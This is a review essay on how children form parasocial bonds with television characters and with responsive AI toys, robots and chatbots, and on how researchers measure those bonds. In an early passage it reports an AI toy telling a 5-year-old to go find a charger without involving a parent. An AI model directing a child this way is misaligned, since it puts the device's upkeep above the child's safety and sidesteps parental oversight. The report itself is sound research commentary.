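# Parasocial bonds between children and responsive AI characters

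## What a parasocial bond is and what changes when the character answers

A parasocial bond is a one-sided friendship in which a person comes to know and care about a performer or character who does not know them. Children form such bonds with television and game characters, and media researchers have had a name for them since 1956. Children now also have toys, robots and chatbots that answer them, and it is unclear how much of what psychologists know about the older bonds applies to bonds with them.

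*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, with a stuffed toy that uses AI to hold a conversation. The children named it Gremmy, tied a bow around one ear, tucked it into a doll bed beside their stuffed animals and kept coming back to it through the day. Days later, one of them mentioned in passing something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran low, the toy's voice told the 5-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting asking a parent, and the child started searching the house.

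A television character could also have taught the girl something, and she could have put a plush version of it in the doll bed, but it could not have answered her.

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" in a 1956 article on radio, television and film. Their model case, according to the encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters*, was the relationship between a television variety show host and the audience at home. The host looks into the camera, chats, and leaves pauses where an answer would go. Horton and Wohl called the result a "seeming face-to-face relationship" in which reciprocity "can only be suggested", a phrase Reagle quotes in *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'*. Reciprocity can only be suggested because, as Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, the viewer's responses never reach the performer.

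Researchers distinguish parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships. Parasocial interaction is the feeling, during one exposure to a character, of being in a social exchange with it. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, define it more strictly, as the viewer's sense that the other party is aware of them and that both know it. A parasocial relationship is an emotional bond that persists between exposures. A 4-year-old who shouts the answer at the screen is having a parasocial interaction. If she asks at bedtime whether the character is lonely, she may have a parasocial relationship. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, trace the distinction back to Horton and Wohl. It matters when interpreting experiments, because a child can be engaged with a robot for half an hour without forming a lasting bond.

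### Bonds that look similar

Parasocial relationships resemble other ties children form, including attachment and identification with a hero. In developmental psychology, attachment is a child's bond with the caregiver she runs to when she is frightened or hurt, and whose presence lets her go off and explore. It depends on the caregiver actually coming when she needs them. A child who identifies with a hero imagines being the hero and feels the hero's danger as her own, whereas in a parasocial relationship she remains herself and wants the hero's company.

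A child decides what an imaginary friend thinks and says, and can overrule it, whereas a television character's personality is written by other people. A comfort object, such as a blanket or a worn toy rabbit, needs no personality. It comforts the child through its smell and feel, so a new one of the same kind may not comfort them.

Gremmy fits several of these. The doll bed belongs to ordinary play with stuffed animals, and the children invented the name and the bow, but the lesson the girl remembered came from outside. A talking toy supplies half of a dialogue that the child would otherwise have made up alone. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) observes that familiar stuffed animals already have meanings for their owners, yet children have rarely had the chance to define the character that speaks from inside a toy.

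### How a character answers

A responsive character is a toy, robot, voice assistant or chatbot with a persona that answers what the child says. Current systems usually produce the answer through a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the child's speech into text. A large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of writing to continue a text plausibly, receives that text with a standing instruction describing its character and generates a reply. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud.

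A robot can give a fitting reply even when its speech recogniser mishears the child. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) reports a test of a guessing game in which a robot gave clues to three preschool children with language difficulties. One clue described an animal that lives in foreign countries, and a child answered "tigel", apparently meaning "tiger". The recogniser passed on "dig", but the language model generated "Almost correct!" with a tag marking the line as excited. The robot spoke the words without the tag. The reply was friendly and suited the child's answer, so the robot would have seemed to the child to understand.

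The persona is often no more than a paragraph of text, and a different paragraph would give the same model a different persona. The storytelling robot in *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?* (2025) runs on an instruction that begins "You are a humanoid robot called iCub". The instruction describes the robot's abilities as those of a child aged 6 to 8 and asks for a story in three steps for a listener of that age, with at most 15 words in each piece.

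The character's memory is also text. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves it and feeds it back in. If the software has saved a note that a child's dog is called Max, and includes that note with her next question, the toy can ask how Max is.

Conventional digital toys mostly select from a fixed set of responses, according to *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026). Mattel's Hello Barbie had speech recognition, but *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) groups it with earlier, constrained systems that handled specific tasks and could not hold an open-ended conversation with a child.

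Four kinds of responsive character turn up in the research:

- Voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, answer questions and carry out commands. Companies sell them as household tools, though Dangol and colleagues cite studies in which children speak politely to them and sometimes count them as part of the family.
- Social robots have a body and some repertoire of gesture or facial expression. Sony's robot dog AIBO is an early example, and laboratories have built many others.
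- AI toys are physical toys that hold open-ended spoken conversation through a language model. Makers include Curio, Miko and Bondu. The toys typically keep a memory across sessions and personalise their replies.
- Companion chatbots are chatbots that people design or use as a friend, partner or fictional character. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples.

The last kind goes furthest in imitating a relationship. Firmino and Vosloo (2025), in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, write that such apps can send messages or voice notes unprompted, share "selfies", recall personal details, describe their own emotions, and accept virtual flowers and chocolates that the user has paid for.

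Most experiments with children before 2025 used characters that followed scripts or were secretly operated by a person, rather than characters run by language models. The second method, in which the child believes the character is acting alone, is called a Wizard-of-Oz study. Both methods control exactly what the character says, so they are good for isolating the effect of one feature. But they cannot show what happens when a language model starts responding in unintended ways after weeks of use.

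Data on how many children use AI characters are limited and quickly become outdated. Firmino and Vosloo cite a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 7 in 10 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used at least one generative AI tool. The survey found that 42% had used it to fight boredom, 18% for personal advice and 15% for companionship. That survey is two years old and excluded children under 13, for whom companies make most AI toys. Dangol and colleagues studied eight children aged 6 to 11, too few to estimate use among under-13s. Three said they used some form of AI every day, one said never, and one was not sure.

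There is even less research on the bond itself. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports about children and AI, published between 2020 and 2025. Only 5.26% dealt with how relationships and attachment form, which would be consistent with two documents out of 38.

### Three properties

Unlike a television character, Gremmy replies in the moment, can draw on a shared past, and appears to have feelings. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), of Drexel University, identified these three properties in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, using Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers.

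The first property is called contingent communication, which means that the system answers a particular user at a particular moment, in words that seem to address what that user has just said. Psychologists who study younger children use the term social contingency when a reply depends on what the child has just said or done. A television character who pauses and then exclaims "That's right!" lacks social contingency, because the praise comes whatever the child says, even if she has left the room.

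The second property is relational continuity, which Namvarpour and colleagues define as the user's interpretation that past interactions remain available as part of an ongoing relationship. Continuity in this sense depends on what the user believes, not on what the system stores. A toy may store every word a child says without her realising it, so she has no sense of a shared past with it. A 5-year-old may also assume that a toy with no memory remembers her birthday.

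The third, perceived subjectivity, is the impression that somebody is on the other side. A stable name and voice, apparent preferences, emotional language and signs of remembering all contribute to it. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that simulated sadness or jealousy can make an attachment feel mutual, though they state that they are not claiming chatbots have feelings or needs.

A character can have some of these properties without the others. Characters in books and films have long had rich personalities, but they cannot answer their audience. ELIZA, a text program from the 1960s that turned the user's own statements into questions, could answer but had no biography and no lasting memory of anyone. A current companion chatbot has a personality, answers the user, and has a lasting memory of them. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that together these properties produce perceived reciprocity,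 the user's sense that the other party gives something back. They offer this as a way of looking at such relationships, not as proof that reciprocity causes attachment or dependence.

The scheme also lacks evidence about small children. A 15-year-old who writes about a chatbot on Reddit can describe guilt, habit and a wish to stop. Only studies of 4-year-olds can settle whether a character that remembers their birthday or speaks in a sad voice affects them in the same way.

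### Whether the word still fits

In 2025 Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its word of the year, with a definition that covers artificial intelligence as well as celebrities and characters in books. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, thinks including artificial intelligence is a plain error. Horton and Wohl described the parasocial encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development", and Banks checks conversational agents against each of those conditions. The two parties take turns, and each turn depends on the one before. Neither party controls the conversation alone. Many agents adapt to the user over time, so the relation can develop. Horton and Wohl also supposed that a viewer owes the performer nothing and can switch off, whereas people put real effort into keeping a chatbot going. The 5-year-old hunting for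 a charger is an example. Banks reads the performer's inability to reciprocate as the core of the concept.

Whether a child's bond with a character that answers is still parasocial then depends on how reciprocity is defined. Banks defines it as "conditional exchanges that are mutually contingent", which requires neither intentions nor equality between the parties. Banks concedes that this definition is minimal and that others include understanding and obligation.

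Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, require more than that. On their account, a conversation with a chatbot only looks two-way. It consists of two lines of one-way communication, one of them a series of statistical functions, and the user supplies the context that makes the replies coherent. The preschooler's "tigel" fits this description fairly well. Their argument relies on the premise that language models handle the form of language without grasping its meaning, which is harder to defend for today's models than it was in 2024.

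Borges and Gill reach a similar conclusion while assuming less. They grant that an agent responds, remembers and adapts, but they still call the bond "parasocial" because the user gives social standing to a system that cannot give it back. In their example, which involves adults, one of them added an AI agent called Liv to his group chats, and a friend was hurt when Liv did not react to a photograph of her baby. The friend cared what Liv thought of the baby, although in Borges and Gill's view Liv was not someone who could care in return.

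Banks responds that parents and children are also unequal, yet nobody calls their relationship parasocial, and that people project thoughts onto their dogs, yet we still count life with a dog as social. The dog comparison seems weaker to me, because a dog wants food and walks and so has some stake in the relationship, whatever its owner imagines. To the charge that the user has fallen for a fiction, Banks replies that people in relationships with chatbots know they are dealing with a machine. The research behind that reply covers users of companion chatbots, so it doesn't show that a 4-year-old knows this about a talking bear.

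Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed studies that apply the concept of parasocial interaction to AI agents and found a tendency to misconstrue it as reciprocal and sociable, now that the agents have become so interactive. The concept was meant for a feeling of exchange where reciprocity is missing. A researcher who finds that children feel listened to by a robot can't conclude from this that the robot and child have a mutual relationship, because the data cover only what the children feel.

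The older distinction between interaction and relationship narrows this disagreement. Banks has the better case about the interaction. When a toy's reply depends on what the child said, the exchange is no longer the one that Horton and Wohl described, and it shouldn't be treated as if the child were talking to a screen. But Borges and Gill have the better case about the relationship, which lasts between conversations. The girl thinks about Gremmy when the toy is switched off, and nothing suggests that the toy thinks about her then. Shah and Murphy-Reuter write that the interaction is "no longer one-sided", but they also point out that a conversational agent has no needs or hurt feelings of its own for a child to consider.

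The choice of word has consequences outside research. Banks quotes a Wisconsin lawmaker who warned of "dangerous parasocial relationships with AI chatbots" among children and teenagers while arguing for legislation. Banks fears that the label marks these ties as unreal before anyone has studied them. Namvarpour and colleagues note that some researchers leave open whether these are relationships at all and study attachment, well-being and harmful dependence directly. This approach suits research with young children, because an experimenter can ask a 5-year-old what she believes about her toy's affection for her.

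## How children bond with television and game characters

Well before toys could hold a conversation, psychologists had an account of how children come to care about a character. Its central model comes from Bond and Calvert, who in 2014 asked parents of children aged 8 and under about their child's favourite media character. A stronger bond was associated with seeing the character repeatedly, having parasocial interactions with it, playing with toy versions of it, and having parents who encouraged the bond.

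The parents answered the questionnaire only once, so the survey can't show whether a child's attachment to a character came before the toys and repeat viewing or after them. A child who already adores Elmo, the red puppet from *Sesame Street*, will ask for the doll and for the same episode again. Experiments and observations of children watching television give some evidence about the order.

### How the bond grows

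Young children often watch the same episode over and over. Nancy Jennings, in a chapter of Forster's *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (2023), attributes the effect of this repetition to reduced uncertainty. People grow closer as they learn to predict one another, and a recorded character is unusually easy to predict because it behaves the same way at every viewing. When researchers repeatedly showed children aged 3 to 5 a single episode of *Blue's Clues*, in which a host asks viewers to help solve a puzzle, the children answered and gestured more with each repetition and understood more of the lesson. Repetition clearly builds familiarity, but the evidence that it builds affection is weaker. A child can know a character thoroughly without being fond of it, and parents name overexposure as one reason preschoolers drop a favourite.

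Television characters invite parasocial interaction by speaking directly to the viewer. At the end of the first *Sesame Street* episode in 1969, the character Gordon turned to the camera and invited the audience to come back. *Blue's Clues* and *Dora the Explorer* later built plots around questions to the viewer. Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, in *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (2020), call the technique a pseudo-conversation because the character pauses for an answer it cannot hear. Preschoolers answer anyway, and according to Jennings, they have told the host of *Blue's Clues* that the clue was on the cow and that they have a puppy too. A preteen girl recalled of her years watching *Dora*, "I believed that I was helping her".

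Preschoolers who answered Dora aloud or with movements also learned more of the plot, though this may be because attentive children both respond more and learn more. In a 2014 experiment by Jessica Piotrowski, children aged 3 to 5 benefited from Dora's invitations to respond only if they already knew the programme. These children may have cared more about Dora, or they may have learned that her pauses were for responding.

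Parents encourage a bond when they repeat a character's lines, suggest that the child copy its behaviour, or compare its troubles with the child's own. In a study of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a programme about handling feelings, preschoolers whose parents did more of this showed more empathy and recognised emotions better, particularly at age 4 and younger. Jennings thinks such parents may be helping the bond form. This is plausible, but the study's outcomes were social skills, so the evidence linking encouragement to the bond still comes mainly from Bond and Calvert's survey.

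A toy version lets the child look after the character and take it to places without a screen. Researchers have tested this part of the model in experiments that measured what toddlers learned.

### Learning from a familiar character

In 2011 Alexis Lauricella, Alice Ann Howard Gola and Sandra Calvert tested 48 toddlers aged 21 months on seriation, or putting things in order by size. One group watched a video of an Elmo puppet arranging cups from smallest to biggest and then nesting them. Another watched the same demonstration by DoDo, a character from Taiwanese television whom the toddlers did not know. The Toy Book's *New Study Says Elmo Helps Toddlers' Early Learning Skills* reports that DoDo spoke "with the same Elmo-like voice". A third group saw no video. When given cups of their own, the toddlers who had watched Elmo did better than both other groups. According to Schroeder and Kirkorian's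 *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* (2016), those who had watched DoDo did no better than those who had seen no video.

Gola and colleagues (2013) made DoDo familiar to toddlers to rule out the possibility that Elmo was simply a better-designed puppet. Starting at 18 months old, one group spent three months watching DoDo videos and playing with a plush DoDo. At 21 months, they watched DoDo demonstrate the cup task and then did better than toddlers who had seen no demonstration. Toddlers who first met DoDo in the demonstration did not outperform the group that had seen none. Within the familiarised group, toddlers who had nurtured the doll during play scored highest. Calvert and colleagues report the same pattern from a 2014 experiment with an interactive toy personalised for each toddler.

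These results support the model, though there are gaps. In the DoDo experiment, one group beat the control group and another did not, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between those two groups. The familiarised toddlers had both the videos and the doll, so it is unclear how much the doll contributed. They had also been in the study for three months, while the others were new to it. Nobody assigned toddlers to nurture DoDo, and a toddler who already looks after dolls at 18 months may be ahead in other ways that help with the cup task.

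Shalom Fisch's capacity model, from 2000, explains how familiarity could help children learn even without affection. A child watching an educational programme has to follow both the story and the lesson using working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. If she already knows who Elmo is, following him takes less effort and leaves more capacity for the lesson. A bond could also add motivation and trust. In a 2016 study cited by Calvert and colleagues, children aged 3 to 6 who trusted a television character more learned more science from that character and applied what they learned better to new problems.

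The advantage of learning from a familiar character is less reliable after toddlerhood. Schroeder and Kirkorian tested 44 children aged 3 to 5½ with games based on the television series *Dinosaur Train*, and how well the children knew the characters did not predict how much they learned. They suggest the lessons in the series and the games overlapped too little for prior knowledge to help. In another experiment, children watched a character build simple gears. They learned better from a live-action human than from an animated animal, but no better from a familiar character than from an unfamiliar one. A stronger parasocial relationship with the character did not help either.

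Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that children's programmes can teach. *Effects of Sesame Street* combines 24 studies with more than 10,000 children in 15 countries and finds positive effects on literacy and numeracy, knowledge of the world, and attitudes to other groups. An older analysis of 34 studies, which Jennings describes, found that television had its greatest effect on kind and cooperative behaviour in children aged 7 and under. Both analyses measure the effect of watching without separating the child's bond with a character from good scripts or clear explanations, so they can't show how much the bond contributes.

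### Games and video hosts

In a game, the child may control an avatar, a figure that stands for her. Her bond with it is closer to identifying with a hero than to a parasocial relationship. The game's other characters, who ask her questions and react to her moves, resemble Dora, except that they can tell whether her answers are right.

However, controlling a game can hinder young children's learning. In Schroeder and Kirkorian's experiment, each child played one game and watched a recording of an adult playing another. The younger half, aged 3 to just over 4, learned about quantities only when they watched. The older half learned about growth either way, but applied the lesson to real objects only if they had watched. Choosing what to touch seems to have taken attention away from the lesson. These experiments tested learning, not the bond, so they don't show whether a child grows fonder of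 a character she can control.

Some reassuring evidence suggests that young children don't trust a character just because it is familiar. In a 2015 touchscreen experiment by Melissa Richards and Calvert, Elmo or an unfamiliar character, DoDo, named pieces of fruit for children aged 24 and 32 months, sometimes wrongly. When the characters then gave different names for a fruit the children had never seen, the children went with whichever character had been right before, even if it was DoDo.

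Children have hoped that television hosts might respond to them since the early days of children's television. On *Romper Room*, a programme set up like a nursery class, the teacher held an empty mirror frame up to the camera and said she could see Mary, Bobby and Tommy. The names came from children who had written in. A child who heard her own name had good reason to think the teacher could see her.

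Online hosts can really respond to at least some of their viewers. *Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* treats the bond between older children and video hosts as an ordinary parasocial relationship that grows through repeated viewing. Live streaming adds chat and paid donations, which the host may acknowledge on air. According to *When Fantasy Feels Too Real*, adolescents who exchange replies or retweets with a favourite media figure on Twitter tend to have stronger bonds with that person. Devoted fans presumably write the most, so the replies may not have caused the stronger bonds. The finding also concerns teenagers and real people, so it is little evidence of how a 4-year-old bonds with a cartoon character.

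### Characters that sell

Recent handbook reviews describe these bonds as mostly benign. In *Parasocial relationships in children and teens*, Bond, Dill-Shackleford and colleagues (2024) call them "generally normative and adaptive" and link them to outcomes ranging from school readiness to psychological well-being. In *Digital Media Use and Overall Youth Well-Being* (2025), Children and Screens tells parents, teachers and clinicians that the bonds are a normal and healthy part of development.

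The best-documented harm is commercial. Companies market to children by inventing a mascot, such as Tony the Tiger for Kellogg's cereal, or by licensing a character children already love. According to *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?*, a company has a lot of control over a mascot it owns but must work hard to make children know and like it. The paper's examples of licensed characters include SpongeBob on yogurt, Disney's *Cars* figures on Hot Wheels toys, and Spider-Man on several kinds of biscuits and snacks.

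In *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters*, Packer, Russell and colleagues (2022) reviewed 20 studies of characters used to market unhealthy food to children under 16. Five of the studies, with children aged 4 to 11, had comparable data on taste. Children rated food on a scale of five smiley faces, and rated it higher when the packet had a character on it. The pooled difference was 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). Packer and colleagues call this a relatively small effect, though small effects can add up across a population.

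This effect may come from the child's bond with the character, or any cheerful face on the packet may be enough. The estimates for mascots alone (0.27) and licensed characters (0.25) were similar. Only the mascot effect was statistically significant, but there were so few studies of licensed characters that the interval was wide. Direct comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar characters are more helpful. Children aged 2 to 6 preferred food with a *Sesame Street* sticker to food with an unknown character. In Belgium, 57 children aged 6 and 7 said they would eat chocolate and cookies more often, and ask for them more often, if the picture showed Kabouter Plop, a gnome they knew, than if it showed an unfamiliar gnome. The unfamiliar gnome also did better than no gnome, so familiarity appears to add to an effect that an unfamiliar character can produce by itself.

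The results for what children actually do are less consistent. Of five studies of consumption, two found an increase (one of them only in how often children said they would eat the food), two found no difference and one was unclear. After playing a game in which Dora appeared with crisps or a soft drink, children aged 4 and 5 were no more likely to choose those products than children who had played other games. In one study of children aged 6 to 9, the unhealthy foods without characters were more popular. None of the 20 studies followed children long term.

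Toys pose a different problem from food because the character is the product. If playing with a doll strengthens a child's bond with the character, as in Bond and Calvert's model, selling her one doll may help sell her the next, though the food experiments don't test this.

Favourite characters may also narrow a child's ideas about boys and girls. When researchers contacted parents again after three years, most of the children had new favourites. The boys' favourites had become more masculine and the girls' more feminine. The characters may have taught the children these preferences, but children of that age also pick them up from everyone around them.

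### What television research predicts for characters that answer

In *Children's future parasocial relationships with media characters*, Calvert's group at Georgetown University forecast "intelligent characters", digital companions that could socialise with children and teach them (Brunick, Putnam and colleagues, 2016). The group argued that designers should draw on what was known about attachment, the human qualities children see in characters, and social realism, which is the child's belief that a character exists or could exist. Calvert's team had an arithmetic game in which a hidden experimenter supplied Dora's replies. In BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers*, Calvert said she hoped to replace the experimenter with software and let each child play with their favourite character.

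If parasocial interaction strengthens bonds as the model predicts, children should bond more readily with a character that answers them than with one that pauses and pretends to hear them. *Young children's use of video as a source of socially relevant information* (Troseth, Saylor and Archer, 2006) provides the clearest early support. When a person on video told two-year-olds where to find a hidden toy, the children did not find it. Other two-year-olds, who first spent five minutes interacting live with a person over closed-circuit video, used the information to find the toy. However, the children had a real human partner, and the experiment tested whether they would use what she told them, not whether they liked her.

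Repetition is harder to reproduce in an AI character. A recorded character becomes familiar partly because it never varies, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A consistent voice and personality might make up for this. If they don't, a child could take longer to feel that she knows the character, even if it responds well to what she says.

The forecast has partly come true. Researchers have since made a conversational version of Elinor, a character from American public television, as the Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence* describes. But Brunick and colleagues started from characters children already loved, and the AI toys now in homes are often not based on a programme. The children Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe had no earlier friendship with Gremmy, so conversation, play and care all began together, with the same object.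 Television research offers little insight into bonds that start this way.

In one advertising experiment that Packer and colleagues reviewed, 363 children aged 6 to 15 watched a seven-minute clip from a *Smurfs* film. They were more likely to choose M&Ms afterwards if the sweets had appeared in the background, and more likely still if the characters had interacted with them. A talking toy could go further and recommend the sweets to a child by name, answer her objections, and mention the sweets again the next day.

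## How the strength of a bond is measured

Nobody can observe a child's fondness for a character directly, so researchers infer it from what a parent reports, what the child says or how the child behaves. In the survey behind Bond and Calvert's model, parents rated a series of statements about their child's feelings towards a favourite character. Bond and Calvert grouped the statements by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three groups, or factors, emerged:

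- Attachment concerns comfort and security. Parents judge, for example, whether the character makes the child feel safe.
- Character personification is the child's treatment of the character as a person. The statements ask whether the child trusts it, thinks of it as a friend or believes it has thoughts and emotions.
- Social realism is the child's belief that the character is real, or that it really does the things it does on screen.

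A child can score high on one factor and low on another. A 7-year-old may find a cartoon dog comforting but know that somebody drew it, while a 3-year-old may be sure the dog exists but not care much about it. If a researcher adds the factor scores into one total, these two children can get the same score.

The factors have also shifted between studies. *Measuring Young Children's Parasocial Relationships* (Aguiar, Richards and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with parents by Calvert's group, found that attachment and personification had merged into one factor. Social realism remained, and the third factor was "humanlike needs", the child's belief that the character has needs such as food or sleep. This matched an earlier result from the same group, and the full study appeared two years later as *Parents' Perceptions of Their Children's Parasocial Relationships* (2019). The factors held steady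 even though most of the children had moved on to new favourites. A questionnaire can therefore work equally well both times without measuring how long a bond with one character lasts.

Some of these questions become ambiguous when the character is a talking toy. Elmo exists only in stories and as a puppet, so a child who says he is real is mistaken. A child who says Gremmy is real may only mean that the toy physically exists. Similarly, a child who says Gremmy needs things may only mean that it has to be charged.

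### From television characters to voice assistants

Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021) applied the same approach to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri in *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents*. According to the Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed Surveys*, 92 parents answered an online survey, 70 of them had a voice assistant at home, and 58 were included in the factor analysis. Their children were aged 3 to 10, with an average age of 5½. Attachment, personification and social realism again emerged as three separate factors.

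In Hoffman and colleagues' survey, parents' answers about voice assistants grouped in much the same way as their answers about television characters. The answers could group this way even if children's bonds with the two differ in strength. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that children form close emotional ties with voice assistants and treat them as humanlike beings with feelings, which goes further than the survey supports.

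Fifty-eight families is also a small sample for the analysis. Hoffman and colleagues ran both an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of related questions, and a confirmatory one, which ideally tests those groups on new answers. Because the sample was small and the children's ages spanned eight years, a few unusual households could have changed the result.

In the survey of parents, children's talk with the assistant and their emotional relationship with it also predicted each other. Talking plausibly builds the bond, and the bond plausibly leads to more talking, but a survey of parents can't separate the two effects. Some of the talk may have little to do with the bond, since a child has to speak to Alexa to get a song.

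### Why one question is not enough

Questionnaires include several questions about the same thing because any single answer is partly due to chance. In an invented example, five parents each rate three statements about their child and a talking toy from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (very true).

| Child | Feels safe with it | Is soothed by its voice | Misses it when it is away | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
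| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 4.3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2.3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

The mean in the last column is the child's score on this subscale. To check whether the three statements belong together, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely the scores spread. Each column of ratings has a variance of 2.5, so the item variances sum to 7.5. The totals have a variance of 16.5, which gives α = 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/16.5) = 0.82. If the ratings of the three statements were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 or higher as acceptable.

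If the survey had asked only whether the child misses the toy, child C would have ranked as the most attached of the five, but she ranks third when all three statements are averaged. Perhaps the toy was away for repair that week, and her parent remembered her crying. Averaging over several questions reduces the effect of such events on the score. In the invented data, the average correlation between two items is 0.6. If the items are interchangeable, 0.6 is also the estimated reliability of a single item, compared with 0.82 for the three together. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item because k − 1 is zero.

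A high alpha does not prove that the questions measure the right thing. Three rewordings of "my child likes this toy" would produce a high alpha without measuring comfort or trust. A parent who overestimates the bond will also tend to do so on every item, which makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate.

### Asking and watching the child

Most 5-year-olds can't fill in a questionnaire, so Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues at MIT developed four spoken and pictorial tasks, described in *Measuring Young Children’s Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (2018). They tested the tasks with 44 children aged 4 to 7, nearly all of them 5 or 6, at three schools in the Boston area. Each child had seven sessions over two months with Tega, a robot that told stories and asked the child to retell them. Tega worked without a hidden operator, used the child's name and occasionally mentioned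 stories they had shared. The children did the tasks near the start and again at the end.

The best-known of the four is the overlapping-circles task, which psychologists first used with adults. The child sees seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and points to the pair that best shows her relationship with somebody else. These children rated their best friend, a parent, a pet or favourite toy, the robot, and a film villain they disliked. The villain, included to check that they understood the task, averaged 1.8 out of 7. The robot averaged 4.55 after the first session and 5.10 after the last, compared with 4.82 and 5.03 for best friends.

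There are several reasons to doubt the apparent finding that seven sessions of storytelling made a robot as close as a best friend. The average ratings of parents, friends and pets also rose between the two tests, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so part of the robot's rise of 0.55 may come from practice with the pictures. The robot's rise was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.092). Kory Westlund and colleagues also compared the averages with a chance level of 3.5, but a child who points at random among seven pictures will average 4, which is only a little below the robot's first score.

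The task's reliability is harder to judge than its alphas of 0.74 and 0.68 suggest, because those figures combine the ratings of all five partners, with the villain's score reversed. They show that a child who puts her parent close tends to put her friend and the robot close too. Closeness to the robot is measured by a single item, which the child answers by pointing. The correlation between children's first and second ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 across the five partners. Kory Westlund and colleagues reply that children change their minds about others, and that they may have had a different best friend in mind the second time. This explanation is reasonable for a robot they had just met but less convincing for their parents, and a single item can't distinguish a real change of mind from a careless answer.

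The second task is an interview about how the robot feels. Children say whether unkindness or having no friends would upset Tega, whether it would help a child, cheer one up or share a secret, and whether it really wants to make friends and really likes them. Each answer scores 0, 1 or 2. Alpha was 0.70 at the start and 0.73 at the end, and would have been 0.78 without the question about secrets. Some children had learned at home or school that secrets are wrong, so that question partly measured obedience. Two children said the robot wouldn't help because it had no legs.

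The average interview total barely changed, from 10.8 to 10.6 out of 14. But a child's first total had almost no correlation with her last (0.05), so the children's rankings changed a great deal. One answer did change on average. By the end, the children were less sure that the robot really liked them, although they rated themselves, if anything, closer to it. A single friendship score would not have shown this difference.

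In the third task, a puppet asked children to describe their best friend and the robot. Descriptions of the robot grew from an average of 26 words to 36, while those of the friend stayed around 40. The fourth task measured how much children revealed about themselves after Tega said it was bad at singing. They offered an average of 1.1 pieces of information near the start and 1.6 at the end. Tega then paused so that children could volunteer something, but the silence mostly led them to ask whether the robot was broken. Children may therefore have said more at the end because they had a closer bond with the robot, or because they had worked out how the conversation was supposed to go.

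Other researchers have asked children to place people and robots relative to one another. In *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016), schoolchildren saw a picture of a circle of classroom chairs, chose seats for themselves, the robot and their classmates, and then explained their choices. The explanations matter because a child may sit next to the robot out of affection or to get a better look at it. The interviewers also asked the children whether they would share food with the robot, tell it a secret or invite it home.

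An earlier MIT paper, *Measuring Children's Long-Term Relationships*, suggests measures that don't require the child's opinion, such as how closely her phrases come to match the robot's. Experimenters can also watch whether she gives the robot a sticker, or how she says goodbye. The child doesn't have to understand a rating scale, but adults teach preschoolers to share and say goodbye, so good manners can be mistaken for attachment. Comparing her behavior with how she treats an unfamiliar robot or a person she has just met can help distinguish the two.

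Sensors can record a child's heart rate or sweating, and one team has measured activity in children's prefrontal cortex during storytelling with a chatbot. These signals can reveal excitement or effort that a child wouldn't mention. But they don't identify the feeling, because a child's heart races from fear as well as excitement.

For middle childhood, the most careful definitions come from *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019), by a group at the University of Amsterdam. It defines closeness as a feeling of connectedness or intimacy that could lead to friendship, and trust as the expectation that the other will keep promises, together with reliance on what it knows and intends. The group later developed separate self-report scales of closeness and trust for children aged about 7 to 11, who rate several statements about the robot for each. This avoids the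 single-item problem but excludes preschoolers. Separate scales are also sensible because a child may believe everything a robot tells her about dinosaurs without wanting it as a friend.

Van Straten and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of children and robots from 2004 to 2017. They judged it too early to pool the results statistically because the studies measured relationships in such different ways. Half the studies had 27 children or fewer, all recruited whichever children were convenient, and 60 collected data at only one point in time, which is too little to show a lasting bond.

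Newer work has the same problem. *AI and the Developing Child*, a 2026 study of 240 children aged 3 to 6, measured social and emotional engagement with an AI version of a television character by their trust, enjoyment and closeness after one episode.

### Parents and children give different answers

When researchers asked young children and their parents similar questions, the answers formed broadly similar factors, though the children's answers about attachment grouped with those about friendship. But only about a third of the pairs named the same favourite character, so most parents were describing a bond with a character that was not their child's favourite.

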